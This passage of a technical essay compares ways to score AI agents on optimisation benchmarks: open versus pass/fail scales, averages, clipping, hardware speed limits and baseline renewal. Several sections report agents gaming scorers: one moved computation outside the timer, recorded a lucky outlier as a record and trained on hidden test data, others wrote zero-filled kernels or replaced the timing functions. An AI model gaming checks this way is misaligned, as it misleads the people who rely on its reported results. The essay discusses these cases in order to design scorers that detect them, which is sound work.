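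METR also has a pass/fail version of RE-Bench, in which a run passes if it reaches the mean score of people who had about eight hours. The best model passes 97% of the time, so a better model can gain at most three percentage points, whether it cuts the script's runtime to 47 seconds or to one second. As a training reward, this score would provide no learning signal in about 78% of groups of eight attempts, because all eight would pass.

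### What an open scale rewards

KernelBench's main metric, fast_p, can be used to compare scales. It is the share of tasks with a correct kernel more than *p* times as fast as the baseline, so at *p* = 0 it is the share of tasks with a correct kernel. It cannot increase as *p* rises, because any kernel that meets a higher threshold also meets the lower ones.

Plotted for every *p*, these shares form a curve, and the average speedup is the area under it. If an incorrect kernel counts as a speedup of 0, then

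$$\text{mean speedup} = \int_0^\infty \text{fast}_p \, dp$$

Other scores give some parts of the curve more weight than others. Suppose a score $f(s)$ is 0 for a kernel that is incorrect or no faster than the baseline, and rises smoothly with the speedup $s$ from there. Its average over the tasks is

$$\text{mean score} = \int_1^\infty f'(p)\,\text{fast}_p \, dp$$

Every open scale is therefore a combination of pass/fail bars, and $f'(p)$ is the weight on the bar at *p*.

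| Score for a speedup of *s* | Weight on the bar at *p* | Gain from 1× to 2× | Gain from 8× to 16× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup above the baseline, *s* − 1 | the same for every *p* | 1 | 8 |
| Logarithm, log₂ *s* | falls as 1/*p* | 1 | 1 |
| Share of running time saved, 1 − 1/*s* | falls as 1/*p*² | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Pass/fail at 1.5× | all at 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Raw speedup is the right choice if a designer mostly wants rare, very large improvements. The share of time saved suits someone who pays for computing by the hour, because once a script costs a tenth of what it used to, further speedups save little money. The logarithm of the speedup rises by the same amount with each doubling, however fast the script already is.

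*Accelerate Bench*, released in November 2026, reports several of these measures side by side. Liu, Li and colleagues gave 16 agents eight hours on each of 32 scientific programs and scored each submission by the share of running time it saved. Nearly all the submissions were correct, so correctness alone couldn't rank the agents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved 67.4% on average and Claude Opus 5.5 saved 59.4%, but Opus 5.5 had a slightly higher geometric mean speedup, 3.94× against 3.83×.

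The order changes because Opus 5.5 had larger speedups on some tasks, and large speedups raise the geometric mean more than they raise the average share of time saved. A safety system also stopped three of its runs, but that doesn't explain the change, since both measures count a failure as no speedup. On the other 29 tasks Opus 5.5 saved 65.6%, still slightly less than Sonnet 5.5's overall average.

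Accelerate Bench also reports the share of tasks with a correct program at least 1.25 or 2 times as fast as the reference, which shows the effect of raising *p*. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra both reach 1.25× on 75% of tasks, but Astra reaches 2× on 53% and Terra on 25%. Raising the threshold also hides differences between other agents. Five of them range from 50% to 69% at 1.25×, but all five score 34.4% at 2×.

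Raising *p* can therefore make strong agents easier to tell apart again, but it makes weaker ones harder to tell apart. Publishing several points on the curve, or every running time, avoids this problem because readers can later apply whatever threshold they need. Small differences at any one threshold still mean little because results vary between runs. When Liu and colleagues repeated complete runs of two agents in Accelerate Bench, the agents' average savings had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 percentage points.

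### Three kinds of average

With an open scale, the method of averaging can matter as much as the score for each task. The geometric mean multiplies *n* speedups and takes the *n*th root, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. The harmonic mean divides *n* by the sum of their reciprocals. If every task took equally long with the original code, the harmonic mean equals the old total running time divided by the new total.

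The table starts with four equal speedups and then replaces one of them with an unusually high or low value.

| Speedups | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 30 | 8.6 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The arithmetic mean is sensitive to one very high value and the harmonic mean to one very low value. This is why a single task could account for a third of the weight in an agent's SWE-fficiency score. The geometric mean treats halving and doubling the speed symmetrically, but a single zero makes the average zero. Designers usually avoid this by counting a failure as 1×, as Accelerate Bench does. An agent then loses nothing by submitting a risky program instead of the unchanged code, even one that will almost certainly fail.

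### Noise, outliers and loopholes

Timing noise can grow quickly on an open scale. If the baseline takes $B$ seconds and the candidate takes $T$, the speedup is $S = B/T$. A small timing error of $e$ seconds changes the speedup by about

$$\frac{S^2 e}{B}$$

so a fixed error matters more and more as the code gets faster. With a 100-second baseline and an error of 0.1 seconds, a speedup of 2× is uncertain by 0.004, but a speedup of 100× is uncertain by about 10. On a natural logarithmic scale the error grows more slowly, from 0.002 to 0.1. The share of time saved is uncertain by 0.001 in both cases.

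Some noise instead grows in proportion to the running time. A logarithmic scale handles this well because a 1% error shifts the score by the same amount at any speedup. On the raw scale, that error adds 0.02 to a speedup of 2× and 4 to a speedup of 400×.

Agents can exploit timing noise by measuring the same code repeatedly. Anthropic describes a session in which Mythos Preview finished an optimisation and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly with identical code. The median time was about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. In its notes, it described the runs as the same code with a lucky measurement. The difference is 1.4%, but at a speedup of 400× it would add almost 6 to a raw score. On an open scale, another lucky run always raises the score unless the scorer times the final code again, whereas an agent with a pass/fail score has no reason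 to continue once it has passed.

Loopholes are a bigger danger because the false speedup can be almost any size. In the training task, Anthropic caught Mythos Preview moving the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured only a lookup. If the script takes 100 minutes without the loophole and the lookup takes a tenth of a second, the measured speedup is 60,000×. A pass/fail reward would count this as one more pass. But if the scorer missed one such trial among 30 and the other 29 averaged 50×, the reported average would be about 2,050×.

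Mythos Preview also found the forecasting task's hidden test data and trained on it. Anthropic's checks flagged both kinds of cheating, and Anthropic excluded those trials from the scores. People examined every run that set a maximum score. They can review a few record results this way, but not the thousands of attempts in a training run.

An outlier in training can also hide differences between the other attempts. Suppose seven attempts in a GRPO group have speedups of 1.2, 1.3 and so on up to 1.8, and a loophole gives the eighth 40×. If the reward is the raw, uncapped speedup, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get between −0.40 and −0.35. The model would learn to repeat the loophole but learn almost nothing from the difference between 1.2× and 1.8×, as can also happen with a threshold reward. The advantages of those two attempts differ by only 0.05, compared with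 0.37 if the reward is the logarithm of the speedup and 1.13 if the reward caps speedups at 3×.

### A score that is open above the reference, but not endless

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) give the fullest comparison of these options in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*. They re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks to find out whether the tasks had become too easy or the scores were discarding too much information. They measured how finely a score ranks the top ten agents by counting the *tiers* among them. A tier is a group whose members are statistically indistinguishable from the best agent in the group.

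In published pass/fail results, the top ten agents formed a single tier on SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix software bugs, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. They formed two tiers on OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use. The top ten on SWE-bench Verified together solved 91% of the tasks, so some remained unsolved. But neighbouring agents typically differed by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, while stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. Allowing scores above the reference would not fix this, because the errors are in judging whether a solution is correct at all.

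The other five benchmarks had released numerical results, which Dong and colleagues scored in several ways. Pass/fail records whether a run met the benchmark's own criterion or, where it had none, a reference. The capped score adds partial credit for getting close to the reference but no extra credit for exceeding it. The extended score also credits results above the reference, up to three times its value.

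| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers, official score | Tiers, pass/fail | Tiers, capped | Tiers, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | 3 | – |

The clearest case for an open scale is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests with no perfect answer. *ALE-Bench* (2025) ranks each agent's result among those of the original human contestants. When Dong and colleagues replaced the official score with pass/fail at the median contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten all fell into one tier. Adding credit above the median restored all three tiers, while partial credit below it didn't help. They warn, however, that only two of the tiers are robust with so few contests.

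The results for the other benchmarks are less favourable to an open scale. Few runs in METR's data beat the human reference, so there was little to gain from scoring beyond it. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, the official pass/fail score already separated the leaders, and the extra range added more noise than information. The official SWE-fficiency score is a harmonic mean with no cap on individual results, yet it separated the agents worst of all because failed tasks dominated it. An open scale therefore helps mainly when many agents have passed the reference, and even then a poorly chosen averaging method can lose the extra information.

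#### Why not just raise the bar?

When every agent passes a threshold, the usual response is to set a higher one. Dong and colleagues tested this on ALE-Bench by dividing the models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later. The table shows how many tiers each score divides the top ten of each group into.

| Score | Tiers, earlier models | Tiers, later models | Earlier models with zero on every task |
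|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail at the median contestant | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass/fail at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass/fail at a bar chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Six bars per task | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 3 | 0% |
| Logarithmic, clipped at 3 | 2 | 3 | 0% |

No single bar worked for both groups. The bar set at the contest winner's level separated the newest models slightly but gave nearly all the earlier ones no credit. Six bars per task worked about as well as a continuous score, as we would expect from the weighted fast_p curve. These results come from one benchmark, and some of the release dates are estimates. The test also covers only higher bars on the same tasks, while a real new version of a benchmark usually adds harder tasks too.

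#### Deriving the score

Dong and colleagues derive the logarithm from two requirements. Changing the unit of measurement, say from seconds to minutes, should not change the score. The score can therefore depend only on the ratio $x = J/J_{\text{base}}$, where $J$ is the agent's result and $J_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline. Credit should also add up when improvements multiply, so that a twofold improvement followed by a threefold one earns the same as a sixfold one:

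$$f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)$$

The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. Choosing the multiple so that the reference $J_{\text{ref}}$ scores 1, and adding limits at 0 and 3, gives

$$s = G \cdot \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

The factor $G$ is 1 if the solution passes the correctness checks and 0 otherwise. On this scale, Gemini's 47-second script scores 1.60, as in the earlier table, and would reach the limit if it ran in about 9 seconds. Ratios mean little for measures without a natural zero, such as many Kaggle metrics, so the proposal uses the linear score with the same limits for those.

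The second requirement is partly a value judgement. Someone who cares about the computing bill would not want the step from 100× to 200× to count as much as the step from 1× to 2×. Still, the logarithm has the practical advantage of reducing the influence of a few tasks on the total. Because results on some ALE-Bench contests vary enormously, 5% of the tasks supplied 79% of the total linear score, compared with 11% under the logarithm.

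The designer dates the two anchors and keeps them fixed for that version of the benchmark. When the anchors are running times, the designer instead keeps the code behind them fixed and reruns it on the agent's machine to remove hardware drift.

Dong and colleagues report cost separately from quality. Six Terminal-Bench agents in the tied top ten differed by a factor of 7.3 in median tokens used per run. But when the researchers combined quality and cost into one score on ALE-Bench, it mostly measured low cost, and the later models' ranking became negatively correlated with their human-style contest ratings.

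#### The case for a clip

Scores can exceed the reference's score of 1 but are capped at 3, mainly because of the denominator in the formula. If the reference solution barely beats the baseline, $\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})$ is close to zero and ordinary results get enormous scores. One SWE-fficiency task has an expert solution with a speedup of 1.001×, so an agent that doubled the speed there would score log 2/log 1.001, or about 693. Dong and colleagues calculate that without the cap, this task would account for a third of the benchmark score, and they also recommend leaving out tasks with such a small gap. With the cap, no task can add more than 3/*n* to an average over *n* tasks.

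*AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune the settings of machine-learning programs, uses a stricter limit for the same reason. Its scores range from −1 to 1, and an agent scores 1 for reaching the designer's anchor. This also limits the effect of tasks with a small gap, but agents get no extra credit for passing the anchor. The clip at 3 leaves room for two more improvements, each as large on the logarithmic scale as the step from the baseline to the reference.

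There is little evidence that 3 is the right limit for the clip, and Dong and colleagues call it a convention. The clip affected only 4% of ALE-Bench runs. They count it in the clip's favour that the earlier top ten formed one tier without it instead of two. But they also report that moving the limit anywhere from 2 to infinity (no clip) left the tiers unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. The stronger argument is that the clip protects against a bad task or a missed loophole, a benefit that an experiment on mostly sound data would not show.

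The clip limits the damage from a loophole, but the scorer should still keep the raw value, because an extreme number can expose cheating. Dong and colleagues ran four models on 13 Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests measure a quantity, compare it with a threshold and then discard it. Their only change to the tests was to print that quantity. On one task, three of the models passed every run, with a median speedup of 10.9× for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3× for the other two. The fourth model had passed two runs by exploiting the test, and both stood out in the printed values.

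If many honest results reach the clip, Dong and colleagues recommend strengthening the reference instead of raising the clip. Anthropic's training task has already reached that point. With the human speedup of 4× as the reference, the clip at 3 corresponds to a speedup of 4³, or 64×. The formula gives Mythos Preview a score of 2.96 for its average speedup on the fixed processor and would give Mythos 5 about 3.06, so the clip would remove most of the difference between them.

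Scores on the kernel task depend heavily on which reference the designer picks. All three models in the April table would score exactly 3 if the reference were the one-hour result of 4×, but 0.97, 0.92 and 1.05 if it were the 40-hour result of 300×. With the 300× reference, an agent would need a speedup of 27 million× to reach the clip at 3.

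## Scoring against a physical or theoretical limit

If a scale ends at the best possible result, its ceiling doesn't depend on how long the designer worked. For GPU kernels, we can estimate that result from the chip's top speeds for arithmetic and moving data. Lin, Modi and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA released *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark built around such limits, in March 2026. "SOL" stands for "speed of light", engineers' term for the fastest time the hardware allows. The benchmark's 235 problems come from 124 AI models and run on NVIDIA's B200 GPU, usually with about 16 input sizes each.

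### Calculating the limit

Suppose a computation needs $F$ arithmetic operations and has to move $D$ bytes to and from the GPU's main memory. If the chip can perform at most $\Pi$ operations and move at most $\beta$ bytes per second, the arithmetic takes at least $F/\Pi$ seconds and the data transfer at least $D/\beta$. The chip can do both at once, so in the best case the slower of the two determines the running time:

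$$T_{\text{sol}} = \max\left(\frac{F}{\Pi},\ \frac{D}{\beta}\right)$$

Stanford Scaling Intelligence recommends this calculation as a check on suspiciously fast kernels. Its example multiplies two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. This needs about 137 billion operations, which take at least 139 microseconds at the H100's peak of 990 trillion per second. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves 101 megabytes, which takes 30 microseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. The limit is the longer of the two times, 139 microseconds. Replacing the negative numbers in one such matrix with zero needs hardly any arithmetic but moves 67 megabytes, so memory bandwidth sets its limit of 20 microseconds.

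When a problem chains several operations, the limit depends on whether the intermediate results have to go through main memory. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2026) give an example in *SOLAR* with two matrix multiplications in a row. The limit is 1.00 microsecond if the kernel writes the intermediate matrix to memory and reads it back, and 0.82 microseconds if it keeps the matrix on the chip. SOL-ExecBench assumes that kernels keep such results on the chip where they can.

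SOLAR calculates the limits. A language model translates the problem's code into a simpler form, SOLAR runs both versions to check that their outputs match, and an ordinary program then counts the operations and bytes. This division of labour matters because a language model made many errors when Huang and colleagues asked it for the limits directly. It got 83% of KernelBench problems right, but only 38% of those taken from larger parts of models. Of its 46 wrong answers, 20 were off by more than a factor of ten.

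### The SOL score

The score combines the limit with a baseline time $T_b$ and the candidate kernel's time $T_k$:

$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\text{sol}}}{(T_k - T_{\text{sol}}) + (T_b - T_{\text{sol}})}$$

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, a kernel at the limit scores 1, and a very slow kernel scores close to 0. An incorrect kernel scores 0. The benchmark's overall score is the unweighted average over all problems.

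The formula is a bent version of the normalised score. If $h$ is the share of the gap between baseline and limit that the kernel has closed, then $(T_k - T_{\text{sol}})/(T_b - T_{\text{sol}}) = 1 - h$, and the score becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{2-h}$$

Closing the first half of the gap raises the score from 0.5 to 0.67, and closing the second half raises it from 0.67 to 1. Saving a second close to the limit therefore raises the score more than saving a second near the baseline.

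Lin and colleagues first applied the score to kernels written by their own agents, with each problem's original PyTorch code as the baseline. The median score was 0.732, which corresponds to closing 63% of the gap. The correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the limit, $T_k/T_{\text{sol}}$, was only 0.10 on logarithmic scales. A kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as $T_{\text{sol}}$.

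This is a good reason to report the distance from the limit, but the SOL score shows little of that distance when the speedup is large. Suppose the PyTorch baseline takes 100 milliseconds, the kernel takes 10 and the limit is 1. The kernel then scores 99/(9 + 99), or 0.92. If the limit were close to zero, so that the kernel was thousands of times slower than it could be, the score would still be 0.91. A kernel with a speedup of $s$ over the baseline scores at least $s/(s+1)$, wherever the limit is. *CompoundingKernel* found that the score and the speedup over the benchmark's baseline ranked 209 problems in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The ratio $T_k/T_{\text{sol}}$ shows how much room is left for improvement.

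Lin and colleagues also test the score by correlating it with the share of the gap closed, and they report a correlation of 0.98. With PyTorch as the baseline, the score is a function of that share, as the second formula shows, so a high correlation was guaranteed. They also report that kernels three times as fast as PyTorch closed from under 20% to over 80% of the gap. A kernel that fast removes two-thirds of the running time, so it must close at least two-thirds of the gap, and figures below that can't be right for any single input size.

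### The baseline still matters

The limit fixes only the top of the scale. The designer's baseline still determines which result scores 0.5, so a better baseline lowers every score except a perfect one. The table shows this for a problem with a limit of 50 milliseconds.

| Running time | Score with a baseline of 100 ms | Score with a baseline of 75 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 100 ms | 0.50 | 0.33 |
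| 75 ms | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 60 ms | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 50 ms | 1 | 1 |

A kernel that runs in 75 milliseconds drops from 0.67 to 0.5 without any change to its code or speed.

SOL-ExecBench's designers planned from the start to change the baseline. They treat the PyTorch code as a definition of each problem, written to be readable rather than fast, and made the agents' kernels the baseline for future submissions. An agent kernel that scored 0.732 under the old baseline now scores 0.5. NVIDIA keeps the new baselines private and reserves the right to replace them as stronger ones appear.

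The tuning budget also limits the baselines. Several agents worked on each problem in rounds, with a fixed amount of time and money, and could build on valid solutions from the previous round. They could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, so they couldn't write low-level code for the B200's newest circuits. Lin and colleagues kept the fastest kernel that passed their checks, and a person reviews any candidate before it becomes a baseline.

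Because these baselines were strong, the next result scored lower than it would have against PyTorch. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, April 2026) reports on a three-week run in which agents from the software company Cursor wrote low-level code for all 235 problems. The agents beat the baseline on 149, with an average speedup of 1.38×, but their median score was only 0.56. On a problem where both NVIDIA's and Cursor's results are at the median, NVIDIA's gap to the limit is 37% of PyTorch's, and Cursor's is 79% of NVIDIA's. Cursor's kernel would have scored 0.78 on that problem with PyTorch as the baseline.

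By November, *CompoundingKernel* had average SOL scores of 0.82 on single operations, 0.82 on fused operations and 0.91 on low-precision kernels. Only two of its 209 kernels on those boards were slower than the baseline, so a pass/fail score set at the baseline could hardly have risen further. The SOL score still had room to rise, though less than it might seem. On the low-precision problems, where a perfect kernel would be about 38 times as fast as the baseline, going from 10× to 20× halves the running time but raises the score only from 0.93 to 0.98.

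As a training reward, the score would avoid the groups of identical rewards that a threshold produces, which give GRPO no training signal. With a limit of 20 seconds, the eight attempts in the earlier example all get different SOL scores, even against the 100-second baseline that they all beat. GRPO then gives the fastest an advantage of +1.41 and the slowest −1.54. Correcting the baseline to 55 seconds changes these to +1.59 and −1.40. With a plain speedup, the baseline error would cancel because it multiplies every reward by the same factor. It doesn't cancel here because SOL scores change nonlinearly with the baseline, but it still distorts the advantages far less than it would with a threshold.

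A designer could also leave out the baseline and score $T_{\text{sol}}/T_k$. The 75-millisecond kernel would then always score 0.67. *CUDABench* (2026) similarly divides the speed a kernel achieves by the speed the hardware allows. One optimised kernel scored 78.6% on an Nvidia A40 and 74.8% on an RTX 4090, although it ran nearly twice as fast on the 4090. The drawback is that the score doesn't show what level counts as good, so if the limit is unrealistically low, an excellent kernel may score 0.2 with no sign that it is excellent.

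*CUDABench* also shows why the limit has to be the same for every solution. The unoptimised version of that kernel ran at 39% of the optimised version's speed on the A40 but scored only 0.4%, so the two versions must have had very different limits.

Similar-sounding percentages can measure how busy the hardware is instead of how close a kernel comes to the minimum possible runtime. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* reached 89% "roofline efficiency" on an H100. That figure comes from a profiler and measures how busy the kernel kept the chip's arithmetic units or memory, whichever was busier. A kernel that needlessly reads all its data twice can keep the memory 90% busy while taking about twice as long as necessary.

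### When the limit is wrong

A calculated minimum runtime can be too low for any kernel to reach. The basic calculation assumes that the chip reads each number from main memory only once, but large problems don't fit in the chip's small fast memory, so a real kernel has to read some numbers again. For KernelBench's single operations, Huang and colleagues found that ordinary PyTorch took 4.3 times as long as the basic limit, but only 1.9 times as long as a limit that accounts for the size of the fast memory. The basic limit therefore overstated the room for improvement. Power limits and overheating can also keep a chip below its official peak speed.

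The opposite error is to set a limit that a legitimate kernel can beat. Precision is a common cause, because the chip handles 16-bit numbers much faster than 32-bit ones. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a limit based on 16-bit arithmetic to check for cheating, even though the problems specify 32-bit inputs and outputs.

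A kernel can also beat the limit by getting the same answer with less work, because the limit is physical only for a particular list of operations, which someone has to choose. Huang and colleagues counted the operations needed to multiply a chain of four matrices from a DeepSeek model. The best of the five possible orders needs about half as many operations as working from left to right, and the worst needs 22 times as many as the best. SOLAR also uses only the sizes of the inputs, not their values, so it would calculate the limit for a full multiplication even with the diagonal matrix that CUDA-L1's kernel handled by scaling each row.

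In an extreme case, Hari and colleagues found a KernelBench problem whose output is always zero. The code multiplies two matrices, takes the maximum of each row, and subtracts the row's mean. Since each row has only one number after the maximum is taken, the subtraction always gives zero. Models often exploited this by writing a kernel that filled the output with zeros. The kernel was correct, but it skipped all the work the problem was meant to test.

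For these reasons, Lin and colleagues treat a time below the limit as a signal to audit both the kernel and the limit. Hari and colleagues flag a kernel if its time is more than 10% below the limit. The SOL formula doesn't give sensible scores for times below the limit. With a baseline of 100 milliseconds and a limit of 50, a kernel that takes 40 milliseconds scores 1.25, and the score grows without bound as the time approaches zero. According to *CompoundingKernel*, the official site appears to cap the score for each input size at 1.

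Most cheating doesn't produce a runtime below the limit, because a kernel that starts far above it can fake a large speedup without crossing it. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 of their agents' submissions, or 14.5%. The most common violation was computing in lower precision than the rules allowed, followed by replacing the functions that measure time. Checks during the run and a language model that read the code caught these, so the limit is best used alongside such methods.

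Each limit also applies to only one chip at one clock speed. SOL-ExecBench locks the B200 at 1,500 MHz, but *CompoundingKernel* ran its search on GPUs clocked at up to 1,965 MHz. Its final kernels appeared to be 5.30 times as fast as the baseline on those GPUs, compared with 4.47 times when most of the timings came from the official site. At the higher clock speed, a perfect kernel limited by arithmetic would take 24% less time than the official limit, and an auditor would wrongly suspect it of cheating.

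The differences between chips are larger. Huang and colleagues calculate that the limit for one block of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, ranges from 0.61 milliseconds on a B200 to 3.56 on an older A6000. The limit's main advantage over a measured baseline is that software updates don't change it. A new chip requires a new limit, but the designer can calculate it from the chip's specifications without owning one. The designer still has to measure the baseline on the actual hardware, and perhaps tune it again.

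### Tasks without a physical limit

Most training tasks have no limit of this kind. The calculation assumes a fixed list of operations, but an agent may change that list to train a model faster. The script behind the first NanoGPT speedrun record took 45 minutes. Even if it had used only 5% of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity, running the same operations at full capacity would have taken more than two minutes, far longer than the latest record of 6.7 seconds.

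The safest substitute for a tuned baseline is the best value the metric allows, such as an error of zero or an accuracy of 100%. No valid result can beat it, but the best achievable result may fall far short of it. AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning tasks, measures distance from this optimum on a logarithmic scale, so going from 90% to 99% accuracy counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%. If 2% of the test labels are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores only 98%, so going from 99% to 99.9% is not real progress.

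An idealised solution with extra information gives a more realistic ceiling. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) uses one to test whether a model can predict which experiment is worth running. At each step, a research agent wrote 15 candidate programs and had time to run one. Picking at random gave an average score of 0.684 on AIRS-Bench. The idealised version ran all 15 and kept the best, but only the chosen program's running time counted towards the 24-hour limit. It scored 0.748 when it chose using the validation data available during the search and 0.759 using the hidden test data. The best real predictor scored 0.729, which is 70% of the way from random choice to the 0.748 ceiling.

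Foster and colleagues describe these as ceilings for greedy selection, which always takes the candidate that looks best now. A strategy that sometimes builds on a worse candidate might beat them. In *CompoundingKernel*, the path to the best kernel on 75 of 235 problems included at least one step that built on a kernel more than 10% slower than the best so far. Better candidates would also raise the ceilings. An idealised solution is therefore a reliable ceiling only for the decision it idealises, with everything else held fixed. The same is true of the RSI-Forge targets that rely on information the agent lacks.

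A reference program can be beaten even if its author had extra information when writing it. For an Accelerate Bench task that involves solving a large system of linear equations, Liu and colleagues wrote their own reference after studying the task and earlier agents' attempts. An agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote a program that was 1.19 to 1.25 times as fast.

A model trained on correct answers is another ceiling of this type, and the weak-to-strong project used one as the top of its scale. The correct answers are a large advantage, so such a model is usually harder to match than a solution the designer tuned by hand. But its performance comes from one training run, and better settings could raise it, so a score above 1 would be surprising but possible. The designer can test the ceiling by repeating the training with other settings and random seeds. If the result hardly changes,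 the ceiling is fairly sound for that model and dataset.

The least certain substitute is an estimate of the lowest achievable loss. In theory, a language model's average loss on text splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of the text and $q$ is the model's prediction. $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the text is, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, which is never negative, measures how far $q$ is from $p$. The floor is $H(p)$, but nobody can calculate it for human writing. Researchers can instead train models of increasing size $N$, fit a curve such as $E + A/N^{\alpha}$ to their losses, and take $E$ as the floor.

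Small measurement errors cause larger errors in $E$. If three models, each twice the size of the last, have losses of 3.60, 3.40 and 3.30, the improvement halves each time and the curve levels off at 3.20. If the third loss were 3.29, the curve would level off at about 3.16, so an error of 0.01 in one loss changes $E$ by about 0.04. Adding more models makes the fit steadier, but $E$ is still a prediction about models that nobody has trained.

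The fitted value also holds only for the type of model and data used to fit the curve. The hint table used in the latest speedrun record cut the loss on some passages far below that of a model without hints, so a floor fitted to models without such a table does not limit a model that has one.

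## Policies for renewing a baseline

Designers can calculate a limit for few research tasks, so most tasks keep a measured baseline, which ages. *Re-baselining* means replacing or re-measuring a baseline after the benchmark's release. A designer can rule it out, do it before every comparison or on announced dates, have each new record trigger it automatically, or retire the task.

### Freezing everything

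To keep scores comparable, a designer can pack the baseline, the scorer and the exact version of every library into a container, a package that recreates the same software on another machine. The designer decides this once, before release, and after that only the hardware and public knowledge can change.

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers. Its tasks come from packages that bundle a paper's code, data and software, and its designers checked that the results could be reproduced. But freezing a benchmark also preserves any mistakes in it. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the 45 tasks in the hardest version and found 15 errors, such as wrong answers in the key, and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts. Earlier agents had rarely got far enough to encounter these problems.

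Results can also change with the hardware, even when the software is fixed. In *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, an agent edits the script that trains a small language model but may not change the separate file that contains the data preparation and the scorer. Each run lasts exactly five minutes, and the score is the model's loss in bits per byte of text, so lower is better. Karpathy (2026) warns that results from different hardware are not comparable, because a faster chip fits more training into the five minutes. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) reports that the unchanged recipe, in a version adapted for Apple chips, completes only 20 model updates on an M4 Mac mini.

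A container can also lead agents to optimise for outdated software. Suppose the baseline takes 60 seconds in the container and an agent's hand-written version takes 50, for a speedup of 1.2. If current libraries cut the baseline to 45 seconds but don't speed up the agent's version, the agent's version is slower than the baseline for anyone using those libraries. Freezing the software works best over short periods, such as a two-month comparison of ten agents on the same machines. Over several years, the designer also has to keep old GPUs running, since old libraries may not support new ones.

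### Re-running the old code

Another option is to keep the baseline's code and time it again on the system the agent uses, as KernelBench's live timing does. Nobody has to decide when to update the number, but it changes whenever library developers or chip makers release something that affects the code's speed.

When the agent system in *AutoScientists* (2026) took on the autoresearch task, it first ran the unmodified script on its own H100 and got 0.99476 bits per byte. This result was the baseline for the other 74 experiments, the best of which reached 0.97769. If the system had used a number from someone else's GPU, part of the difference could have come from the hardware.

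One measurement at the start is enough if nothing changes during the work. For timings, which can drift as a machine heats up or other programs use it, the designer should alternate between the baseline and the candidate. This requires at least one extra run per comparison and adds noise. If each measurement has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so comparing one run of each is about 41% noisier than comparing one candidate run with a baseline averaged over many runs.

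Live re-measurement can't account for progress in methods, and it sometimes makes the baseline weaker. The NanoGPT speedrun's 21st record ran slightly slower on a newer PyTorch, so an agent measured against it live would have had an easier target. Eventually a new library version will stop the old code from running. Someone then has to repair it, and if the repair changes its speed, the result is a new baseline, even if it isn't announced as one.

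### Replacing the baseline on a schedule

Computer engineers have dealt with ageing baselines for decades. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit founded in 1988, publishes a CPU suite that measures how fast a computer runs a set of real programs, such as a compiler and a weather model. On 5 May 2026, SPEC replaced its 2017 suite of 43 benchmarks with a new one of 52 (SPEC, 2026).

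SPEC's new reference machine is a Lenovo server with an Ampere eMAG processor introduced in 2019. According to ServeTheHome, a technology site, it ends a long run of SPARC reference machines. The score for each benchmark is the running time on the reference machine divided by the time on the machine being tested. In SPEC's example, the reference machine took 37,556 seconds to run a program that plays the board game Othello, and the tested machine took 2,956, for a score of 12.70.

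An old and unusual machine may seem a strange choice of reference, but it has no effect on how two tested machines compare. SPEC combines the scores with a geometric mean. If the reference takes $R_i$ seconds on benchmark $i$, machine A takes $A_i$ and machine B takes $B_i$, the ratio of their overall scores is

$$\frac{\left(\prod_i R_i/A_i\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_i R_i/B_i\right)^{1/n}} = \left(\prod_i \frac{B_i}{A_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

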